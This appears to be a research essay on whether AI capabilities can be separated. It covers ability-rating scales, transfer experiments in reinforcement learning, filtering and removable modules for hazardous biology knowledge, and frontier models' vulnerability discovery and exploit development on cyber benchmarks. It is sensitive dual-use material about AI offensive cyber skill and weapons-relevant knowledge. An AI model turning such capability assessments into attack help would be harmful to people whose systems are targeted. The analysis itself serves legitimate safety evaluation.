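The averages don't show how much the results differ between kinds of model. On unseen benchmarks, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and gaps in the combinations of demands that the battery covers. Both problems are probably worse for current models. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the first version.

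Microsoft's announcement of the work, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will do on new tasks. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.882 for predictions about GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not the share of predictions that were right. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right 71% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

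### How many abilities a prediction needs

The ADeLe Team argues that factor studies reach conflicting answers because, unlike studies of people, they lack a stable population and a wide range of tests. If nearly every model of a generation has an ability, or nearly every model lacks it, the ability doesn't explain differences between them, so no factor appears for it. The team cites Burnham's test battery as an example of one that is too narrow, because it consisted mostly of reasoning and mathematics tests.

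This is probably part of the explanation, but the answer also depends on the scale of the scores and the rule for counting factors, even when the models and tests are the same. The team also calls it inconsistent to say that models have one to three abilities but uneven strengths. However, factor analysis counts the ways models differ from one another, which can be far fewer than the abilities they have.

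The evidence for ADeLe has a similar gap. Zhou and colleagues found mostly low or moderate correlations between the demand ratings, and concluded that the scales capture distinct abilities. These correlations show that a question can require a lot of one ability and little of another, but not that a developer could build a model with a lot of one and little of the other.

It is also unclear whether all 18 scales are necessary. The preprint reported that assessors using only the six most informative scales predicted about as well as those using all 18, but the published paper reports that no reduced set came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power.

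An informal Bayesian extension of the ECI, from August 2026, tests the value of extra dimensions more directly. It estimates a range of plausible values for each ability, instead of a single best one, and includes groups of people as test-takers alongside the models. It uses the adding version of IRT with four abilities. The researchers named these after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each:

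- "fluid intelligence", from visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI
- "scientific knowledge and reasoning", from GPQA, FrontierMath and WMDP, which tests knowledge relevant to weapons
- "agentic capabilities", from long tasks such as SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index
- "legacy QA", from older question-answering tests that few recent models have taken

The four axes predicted individual scores from the remaining scores much better than one axis did. The comparison used the log score, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities each version gave to the actual results. Four axes scored about 1,000 higher than one (standard error 33) and about 191 higher than three (standard error 14). A difference in log score doesn't convert directly into percentage points, so it is hard to compare with BenchPress's errors.

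Some of the gain may come from including people, who find the visual puzzles easy and graduate science hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single axis can't fit both patterns. The data are also sparse, with 6% of the table filled and about six scores per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs settled on different sets of axes. To get a single set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

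The grouping still helps in judging one skill from another. It places programming on the same axis as other long practical tasks, and advanced mathematics on the same axis as scientific knowledge. Burnham's second component also separated multi-step computer work from mathematics, although the two analyses share much of their data.

### Whether human categories and model judges can be trusted

Many of ADeLe's scales adapt categories from human psychology. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) objects to giving models human tests because models don't belong to the population used to calibrate those tests, and because the trait a test measures may not exist in a model in the same form.

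*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of workplace questionnaires, gives mixed evidence. It had language models answer four questionnaires and compared the grouping of their answers with that of human answers. The models' answers showed the human grouping for questions about work performance. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, similarity to the human grouping averaged 0.859, where 1 means identical, but random groupings averaged 0.764, and ten models did no better than chance. On all four questionnaires, the general factor accounted for 8 to 12 percentage points more of the common variation in models than in people.

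Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, reached a more negative conclusion about personality. They compared three models with people and found that two established questionnaires did not measure similar traits in the models. Neither study tested ability, where answers are right or wrong, so both are only indirect evidence against ADeLe. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies a more relevant method to a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. The method looks for questions that are unusually easy or hard for chatbots compared with human learners, after allowing for overall performance.

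ADeLe avoids the first objection because it doesn't use human norms to score models. Zhou and colleagues reply to the second that they drew on research into animals and AI as well as people, and did not assume that abilities correlate as they do in humans. The ADeLe Team adds that the initial choice of categories matters little as long as someone checks how well they predict. That is a fair defence of the scales as predictors, but in making it the team gives up much of the claim that the scales describe a model's abilities. A model may also answer a demanding question from memory, which the scale for unusual tasks can only partly detect.

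A language model used as the judge can also misjudge difficulty. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Zhou and Xu (2026) asked several models to label the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. All of them had trouble labeling the hard questions, and GPT-5.4 in particular tended to underestimate difficulty. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a similar result for ten models on a 1,031-question national test in Brazil, but notes that models can still partly distinguish easier questions from harder ones.

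That may be enough for prediction. A random forest splits questions at cut-off points, so it can adapt to a judge that consistently rates one level too low. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models. Its ratings seem unlikely to have favoured it, since it was also the most predictable for the two assessors that didn't use them.

The ability levels are more vulnerable to this problem, because a judge that underrates hard questions also lowers the level at which a model seems to fail. If newer judges rate more questions as easy, replacing GPT-4o with one of them would change the scale, and a model's ability levels could fall even if the model stayed the same. ADeLe's detailed rubrics and examples may limit this, since they specify what each level requires instead of relying on the judge's general impression of difficulty. Rating the same questions with several generations of judge would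 show how much the scale changes.

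## Experiments that train or remove one capability and measure the others

Two capabilities are separable if a developer could raise or lower one while the other stayed nearly unchanged. To test this, researchers have to change one thing about a model's training and measure both capabilities afterwards, because comparing finished models can't establish separability.

Two capabilities may also be separable in only one direction. A developer might remove attack skills from a model without harming its programming, but find that every improvement in programming makes the model better at attacks. Researchers therefore need experiments that add a capability as well as experiments that remove one.

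### Choosing a control

Suppose a model's cyber score rises from 10% to 14% after its developer trains it on a billion more tokens (words or parts of words) of program code. If an identical copy reaches 13% after a billion tokens of ordinary text, most of the gain came from extra training of any kind. The code itself contributed

$$(14-10)-(13-10)=14-13=1 \text{ point}$$

The starting score cancels out, so the comparison that matters is with a twin that had an equal amount of different training.

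When experiments vary the data used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, it isn't obvious what should be held equal. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, 2024) used two designs. The "competitive" design keeps the total amount of data the same, so adding code means removing ordinary language. The "additive" design keeps the amount of language the same, so adding code means more training overall. The code itself may therefore not be the cause when a skill gets worse in the competitive design, where the model saw less language, or improves in the additive design, where it had more training.

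Petty found that a higher share of code in the training data improved performance on mathematics and on tasks with strictly structured answers, such as translating sentences into a formal notation. It could also harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world.

### Changing the mix of pretraining data

Effects can differ even between tests that share a label. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports on models pretrained on nine data mixtures that were 25%, 35% or 45% code. Among models with a billion parameters, those trained on more code tended to score lower on two tests of physical common sense, HellaSwag (a correlation of −0.94) and PIQA (−0.77). The correlations were positive, between 0.24 and 0.51, on three tests that the paper classes as social reasoning. The paper suggests that code contains few descriptions of the physical world but may help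 with more abstract reasoning.

The evidence for the negative correlations is much stronger than for the positive ones. With nine mixtures, a correlation must be larger than about 0.67 in size for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and none of the positive correlations is that large. Correlations also measure how consistently the scores changed with the share of code, not how much they changed, so even −0.94 could describe a small drop.

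*Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) used a tighter design, varying only 30% of the pretraining data. Adding examples of the same kind of task detectably changed performance on only 14 of 27 tasks. Task families also ranked differently by how readily the models learned them than by how much they helped with code.

This matters to anyone who hopes to infer transfer from a training curve. The same researchers tried a scheduler that automatically chose training data according to the model's prediction error. Within 5,000 steps, it had cut the source most relevant to code to below 5% of the mixture, and the resulting model did worse on code than all three controls with fixed mixtures.

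### Reinforcement learning on one kind of task

Many recent transfer experiments use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program marks them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, used a common version that compares each attempt's reward $R$ with the rewards of the whole group:

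$$A = \frac{R-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts are right (a reward of 1) and six are wrong (0), the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an $A$ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model shifts towards the right ones. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore mostly strengthens what a model can already do occasionally.

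Li and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on one domain at a time. Mathematics came from a general collection or from CountDown, which asks for a target number built from given numbers. The other domains were programming and logic puzzles. These are the changes in average score, in percentage points, for the version that had already had instruction training:

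| Trained on | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| General mathematics | +3.8 | −7.1 | +6.5 |
| CountDown | +17.5 | −2.3 | +6.0 |
| Programming | +1.5 | +3.4 | +4.0 |

Programming practice raised puzzle scores about as much as it raised programming scores. It also raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 69.0% to 72.0%, almost as much as general mathematics training did (to 72.6%). But a three-point gain is only 15 problems, which is not far beyond chance variation.

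The copies were trained differently, so they can serve as controls for one another. Puzzle scores rose by 4.0 to 6.5 points after training on either mathematics or programming, so most of that gain probably came from something the two have in common. The gain also varied by type of puzzle. After general mathematics training, scores on puzzles about who is lying rose from 10.1% to 25.0%, while scores on Zebra puzzles, which require filling in a grid of facts from clues, fell slightly.

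Some of the changes have little to do with reasoning. The base model, which had no instruction training, scored 0.3% on Zebra puzzles. After training on programming, it scored 31.2%, almost the same as the instruction-trained version with no extra training. The base model probably learned to present its answers in a form that the marking program recognized, since programming exercises seem unlikely to have taught it logic so quickly.

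Training on one skill can also appear to harm another when the model has only changed how it writes its answers. When the base version did worse on mathematics after training on code, Li and colleagues found that it had picked up rigid habits that made its answers hard to extract. Such habits may also explain the largest loss in the study, where CountDown training cut the base version's average programming score from 67.5% to 29.6%. The instruction-trained version lost only 2.3 points.

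Other experiments also show that some domains gain much more than others from training on different domains. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained the base version of Qwen3-4B on four domains separately. All four improved its mathematics. Training on other domains raised its science scores somewhat, but logic and puzzles each improved mainly from training on that same domain. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly reports that mathematics, code and science gained a good deal from training on other domains, while logic, simulation and tables gained little.

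That paper's explanation is that pretraining had already given the model deep knowledge of mathematics, code and science, and reinforcement learning drew it out. Easier tasks in mathematics and code benefited most readily, as expected if the model could already do them some of the time. Transfer of this kind is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears to be. By the same reasoning, training on coding might bring out attack skills in a model pretrained on a lot of text about security, but do little for one that was not.

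Training sometimes improves a model more outside the trained domain than inside it. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one category of generated problems and tested it on categories it had not trained on, with three runs for each comparison. Training on games did little for game scores but raised algebra scores by 21.8% and scores on a "cognition" category by 13.1%, so testing only games would have missed most of the change.

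The way a model works on problems can also transfer between subjects. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use a code tool on mathematics problems alone. In physics, biology and other subjects, the model's accuracy, number of tool calls and answer length changed in the same direction as in mathematics. The paper concludes that the model had learned patterns of tool use that don't depend on knowledge of the subject.

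### Software training and security challenges

Wang and colleagues suggest that models fine-tuned for SWE-bench did badly on CyberGym because software repairs often involve a small local change, whereas reproducing a vulnerability requires reasoning across a whole project.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the before-and-after test that this comparison lacked. The table gives the share of 323 capture-the-flag challenges that each model solved before and after Zhuo and colleagues trained it on security. In these challenges, which range from high-school to professional level, the solver has to get past a system's defenses to find a hidden piece of text. One of the models, SWE-agent-LM, is a Qwen2.5 coding model that other researchers had already trained further on software engineering.

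| Model | Before security training | After security training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 7B | 0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 32B | 12.7% | 26.3% |

The strength of the evidence in the first column depends on which Qwen2.5 model was tested, and two papers label it differently. *Cyber-Zero* identifies it as the general instruction-trained model. A companion paper by the same team, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lists identical scores under the name of the coding model, which was SWE-agent-LM's starting point. If the companion paper is right, software training cut the larger model's score from about 75 solved challenges to 41. Otherwise, the table compares two related models that differ in more than the software training.

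Under either label, the table shows no sign that software training improved security skill, though the training may not have reduced it either. The smaller SWE-agent-LM failed every challenge, including the high-school ones, which looks more like trouble with unfamiliar tools and commands than a lack of ability. After the same security training, it almost exactly matched the other 7B model. The larger SWE-agent-LM finished 1.6 points behind its counterpart, so its earlier software engineering training gave it no visible advantage.

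Narrow training on software repairs therefore seems to have little effect on skill at security challenges in models of this strength. The result may not apply to broader training in code, which also teaches a model how systems work and fail.

Security training itself worked well. Zhuo and colleagues produced 9,464 examples by having one language model play the contestant while another imitated a computer terminal, using solutions that people had published online. Training on these examples raised the newer Qwen3-32B's score from 22.0% to 33.4%. In the companion study, training on 486 successful attempts at working copies of real challenges raised it to 31.9%, a gain of about ten points. A developer who watched only coding scores would have had no particular reason to expect that gain.

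### Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data

Researchers who try to remove a capability have mostly worked on knowledge related to weapons. They usually test for it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2024. Its biology questions cover facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but indicate more hazardous knowledge, so the test is a proxy for that knowledge.

Work in 2024 concentrated on unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it does badly on a target topic but keeps its other abilities. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlearning often left knowledge that people could still elicit, or damaged useful capabilities. Suppressed knowledge can also return with further training. Researchers have since focused more on preventing a model from learning the material at all.

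O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They built two filters from a list of 6,178 technical terms that occur mainly in papers on hazardous topics. The strict filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The milder filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and removed about half of them.

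Removing documents leaves less training data, so O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining data. This kept the comparison fair by training every model on the same number of tokens.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Milder filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, choosing among four answers | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
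| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

Guessing would score 25% on the WMDP questions, so in the first row the milder filter halved the model's margin above chance, from 18 points to 9. In the second row, the model rates how likely each answer is without seeing the others, which makes it harder to answer by elimination. The strict filter brought that score down to chance. General scores barely moved, apart from a seven-point rise on LAMBADA that is probably mostly noise, since O'Brien and colleagues report scores of both 47.1% and 51.9% for the unfiltered model in different parts of the paper.

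Ordinary biology is a harder case than these general tests because it is closest to what the filter removes. An overall MMLU score would barely show a loss there, because only four of the 57 subjects are biological or medical topics close to the filtered material. If scores on all four fell by ten points, the average across subjects would fall by only 0.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues measured school and college biology separately for this reason, and their main claim is that there was no net loss outside biology.

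Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested this boundary more directly. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one with and one without material that a classifier had flagged as relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part above chance:

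$$1-\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=1-\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.33$$

Scores on harmless chemistry and biology questions did not fall significantly, and neither did scores on prose, code, mathematics or MMLU as a whole. The mathematics results were noisy, however, and harmless chemistry and biology suffered most when the team filtered more aggressively. Filtering can therefore remove dangerous facts without significantly harming knowledge of the sciences they belong to, but the harm grows as the filter removes material closer to ordinary science.

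Neither study measured the ability to make a weapon, and WMDP has serious flaws even as a measure of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They removed 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other language models had all answered them correctly from the options alone. The first row of the table uses the remaining 868. The strict filter appeared to lower accuracy by 12.9 points on the full set, compared with 8.5 on those 868.

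The filtered model might have scored badly because the filter had also removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained both models on almost 100,000 documents of such questions, with hazardous biology removed. Both improved by about two points and the gap between them remained, which supports the claim that the filtered model knew less. But when they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, scores on the hazardous questions often rose, even though the models had learned no correct facts from the false text. The researchers suspect that exposure to biological language helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

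Commercial developers also filter pretraining data, but they publish too little for others to learn from the results. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it removed hazardous biosecurity material from the pretraining data of its open-weights model. O'Brien and colleagues note that no company mentioning such work has said precisely what it removed or how it checked the effect.

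### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering the training data produces one model with a fixed set of gaps. Developers can instead let the model learn everything but store the sensitive knowledge in a part of the model they can remove. This also gives a cleaner experiment, because they can compare the same trained model with and without that part.

An early version appeared in *Gradient Routing* (2024). While training a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers directed the updates from 20 virology-related words to a small set of its parameters. After they removed that set and briefly retrained the model, its prediction error, or loss, rose much more on hazardous biology (by 0.182) than on general educational text (by 0.032). If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these increases raise perplexity, the effective number of words the model is choosing between,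 by about 20% and 3%.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used a similar method to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. For the same loss of biology knowledge, the method preserved more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did, although training took more computation. It was also less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering, where the whole model learns from any hazardous document the filter misses. In a separate experiment with two languages, very little knowledge of the target language leaked from unlabelled text into the parameters meant to stay free of it.

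The latest version, called GRAM, comes from the company AE Studio and Anthropic. AE Studio's newsletter, *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*, links to a paper accepted for the ICML conference in 2026. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes how it works:

1. The developers add extra neurons to every layer of the model and divide them into modules, one for each sensitive topic.
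2. On ordinary text, the model learns in the usual way.
3. On text about virology, say, the model uses its general knowledge to make predictions, but only the virology module learns from the result. The general parameters stay frozen.
4. After training, the developers can delete the module or leave it in place for trusted users.

One experiment used GRAM to train a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Each module can be kept or deleted, so a single training run gives 16 possible combinations. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its topic out of the training data, and it didn't harm general performance. GRAM matched filtering at every model size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the performance gap between keeping a module and deleting it widened as models grew.

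Two of the four topics, cybersecurity and programming, are closer to skills than to collections of facts. But Anthropic measured how well the models predicted text, and did not test them on practical tasks. A model without the cybersecurity module might be worse at predicting the next word of a security article but still be able to find a flaw by reading code carefully.

### Whether knowledge separates more easily than skill

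Taken at face value, the two sets of experiments suggest that facts about a topic are easier to isolate than general skills. Filtering lowered scores on one test of hazardous biology to near chance without changing general scores. Reinforcement learning in one domain often changed results in several others.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial explanation for this. A scientific fact is precise and comes from a small fraction of the training documents, so a developer can find those documents and remove them. Toxic language requires no precise knowledge, and other researchers have found that filtering toxic text doesn't reliably make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues contrast knowledge with behavioural tendencies, but reasoning skills are probably hard to filter out too. A model can practise finding errors on almost any code or mathematical proof, so there is no small set of documents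 to remove.

Another of their experiments separates knowledge from skill within a single subject. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still understand and use them, so a closed-book test would underestimate what such a model could do with a search tool.

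Cyber skill also depends partly on knowledge. In their companion study, Zhuo and colleagues gave models published solutions to some of the 658 training challenges, with the final answers removed. The share of challenges Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved rose from 36.2% to 46.4%, even though only 23% had a matching solution. Removing written accounts of attack methods from the training data might therefore lower a model's cyber score, but a model with good general programming skill could regain some of the loss by looking the methods up.

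The experiments that added a capability fit less neatly with the hypothesis that reasoning is one common skill. If it were, training on mathematics should have helped with logic puzzles as reliably as it helped with mathematics, and software training should have helped with security challenges, but often the gains didn't carry over. Skills can be quite separate in small models, at least when developers try to add them through narrow training. Some of the transfer that did occur may reflect better presentation of answers.

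The two sets of experiments are also hard to compare. One removes documents during pretraining and tests factual recall, while the other mostly gives a pretrained model more practice and tests problem-solving. A fair test would apply the same method to both kinds of capability. Researchers could filter hazardous biology out of one model's training data and software exploitation out of another's, match the amount of training, and give both models closed-book questions and practical tasks. GRAM comes closest, but it lacks the practical tasks. I think the hypothesis is more likely right than wrong, mainly because of the open-book result, but nobody has yet shown that a practical skill such as exploitation is hard to remove cleanly.

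Model size limits both sets of evidence. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance on the hazardous questions, so filtering could not have lowered its score much. A much stronger model might work out missing facts from the surrounding science. O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, expects that aggressive filtering may work for a while but will stop working as models improve. The GRAM results are more encouraging because the effect of deleting a module grew with model size, but 5 billion parameters is still far smaller than a frontier model. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. *The Magic Correlations* cautions that effects of the data mixture in small models may not extend to larger ones. Anthropic's attempt to reduce cyber skill in Claude Opus 4.7 is a rare case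 of a developer trying to separate a dangerous capability from general knowledge in a full-scale model.

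## Coding and cyberoffense in frontier models

Researchers outside AI labs cannot retrain a frontier model to see what changes, but they can learn some of the same things by comparing the models released in 2026. Anthropic released several Claude models that year and briefly described how it handled cyber skill in their training. It says it did not train Mythos Preview or Opus 5 for cyber skill, and that it tried to limit that skill in Opus 4.7. Each release is therefore a natural experiment, in which the developer changed something for its own reasons and others can study the results.

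These experiments have no control, because Anthropic hasn't released a version of any of these models that is identical except for the change being studied. Its statements are the only evidence of what it changed. If cyber scores rise without targeted training, the skill may follow from general ability, or the newer model may have been trained on more text about security. If cyber scores stay flat while coding scores rise, the two skills may be separable, or the cyber scores may already be near the test's maximum.

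### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Cyberoffense requires at least two skills. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development means turning a known weakness into unauthorized access.

ExploitBench measures how far a language model can get in turning a software flaw into a working attack (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). It uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. If a flaw lets the browser write past the end of a piece of data, crashing the browser proves that the flaw exists. To take control, an attacker has to steer the faulty write to a chosen place in memory, use it to read and change other data, escape the sandbox that walls off a web page's code, and then run a program. The benchmark divides this path into 16 achievements that a program can check, ending with arbitrary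 code execution, the power to run any code inside the V8 process.

Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. But *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

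A little arithmetic shows why exploit skill might lag and then jump. If an exploit takes ten steps and a model completes each step 70% of the time, it completes the whole chain with a probability of

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

If an exploit takes ten steps and a model completes each one 70% of the time, its probability of completing the whole exploit is about 0.03. At 90% per step, the probability is 0.35, about twelve times as high. This example assumes that one failed step ends the attempt and that failures are independent, whereas real models can retry. But a steady gain in general reliability could still produce a sudden gain in exploitation, even if nobody had trained the model for it.

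### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected partners in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company did not explicitly train the model's cyber skills, which they describe as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the improvements that help the model repair software flaws also help it exploit them.

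The table compares the model with Opus 4.6. The programming scores come from *Claude Mythos Preview*, a forum post that collects Anthropic's figures. The last row comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 53.4% | 77.8% |
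| CyberGym (reproducing described flaws) | 73.8% | 83.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz, crashes in the two mildest grades | about 260 | 595 |
| OSS-Fuzz, full control of a program | 0 | 10 |
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, flaws exploited out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, full code execution out of 41 flaws | 0 | 21 |
| "The Last Ones", average steps out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model searches widely used open-source programs for flaws without hints. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many of the milder crashes as Opus 4.6, but it also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none. The gain looks unremarkable on CyberGym, the older and better-known test, though it would have looked larger before Anthropic revised Opus 4.6's score from 66.6% to 73.8%.

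These results are consistent with Anthropic's explanation but can't confirm it. Programming and cyber scores rose together, as they would if general ability drove both. They would also have done so if Anthropic had used a larger model, or if its training data had contained more technical writing about memory errors. The phrase "not explicitly trained" excludes exercises designed to teach attacks, but not millions of ordinary debugging problems, some of which require the same knowledge.

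AISI's tests provide some independent support for the size of the gain. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network that the model has to attack through a chain of dependent steps) that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. It failed to complete another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems. Because it got stuck on the range's ordinary computers, the failure is weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial equipment.

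### The cyber index and the general index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a cyber version of the ECI. It compares new models with the linear trend in scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

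The intervals overlap, although some of the uncertainty is in the trend line and so affects both models in the same way. Epoch AI attributes earlier claims that the two models were equally good at cyber tasks partly to a checkpoint of Mythos Preview saved before training finished, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests used in the comparison were also nearly saturated. The gap became clear once researchers ran the released version on harder tests such as ExploitBench.

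Mythos Preview stood out less on general capability than on cyber skill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus observed that it was not far off trend on the general index. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model uses an internal version of that index, on which the recent trend was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the break between them was placed. Both results are uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely. If Marcus is right, an estimate of the model's cyber skill based on its general index score would have placed it several months behind its actual level. The error could also have been modest, since the lower end of Epoch AI's interval is only three months.

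Most of that lead is in exploitation. There is no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at how many flaws companies disclosed. Across 21 organizations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also offered up to $100 million in free model use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running it.

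Two other pieces of evidence suggest that older models were already good at finding flaws. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic presented as examples of Mythos Preview's work. This evidence is limited, because recognizing a known flaw is easier than searching a large project for an unknown one. In curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had reportedly scanned the code before, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

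### Cyber and software time horizons

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's data, at the same 80% success rate.

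The February cyber estimate, a doubling time of 4.7 months, means the horizon grows by a factor of 5.9 over a year. The factor is 7.2 for the software estimate of 4.2 months, and only 2.8 for the November cyber estimate of eight months. The cyber estimate therefore changed far more between November and February than it now differs from the software estimate. AISI found that the February figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

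Similar growth rates in coding and cyber skill are weak evidence that one drives the other, because both also rise with release date. Deviations from the trend are more informative. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's cyber trends, while adding Mythos Preview to METR's series shortened the software doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, a contrast similar to the one between the cyber index and the general index. But one new model can't change a fitted slope much, so Mythos Preview may still have been well above the software trend.

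The cyber suite has also become too easy to measure how far ahead these models are. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

### Claude Opus 4.7: an attempt to hold cyber skill back

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning it tried to lower them without lowering the model's other capabilities. It did not describe the method.

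Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% on CyberGym, compared with 73.8% for Opus 4.6, while other abilities improved. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, reports that Anthropic emphasized gains in advanced software engineering. The Decoder reports that accuracy on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, rose from 57.1% to 80.6%.

The 0.7-point drop is about 11 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks. Task sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the two scores are effectively equal. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi also interprets Anthropic's evaluations as showing that the two models have similar cyber skill, although Opus 4.7 was more capable in general.

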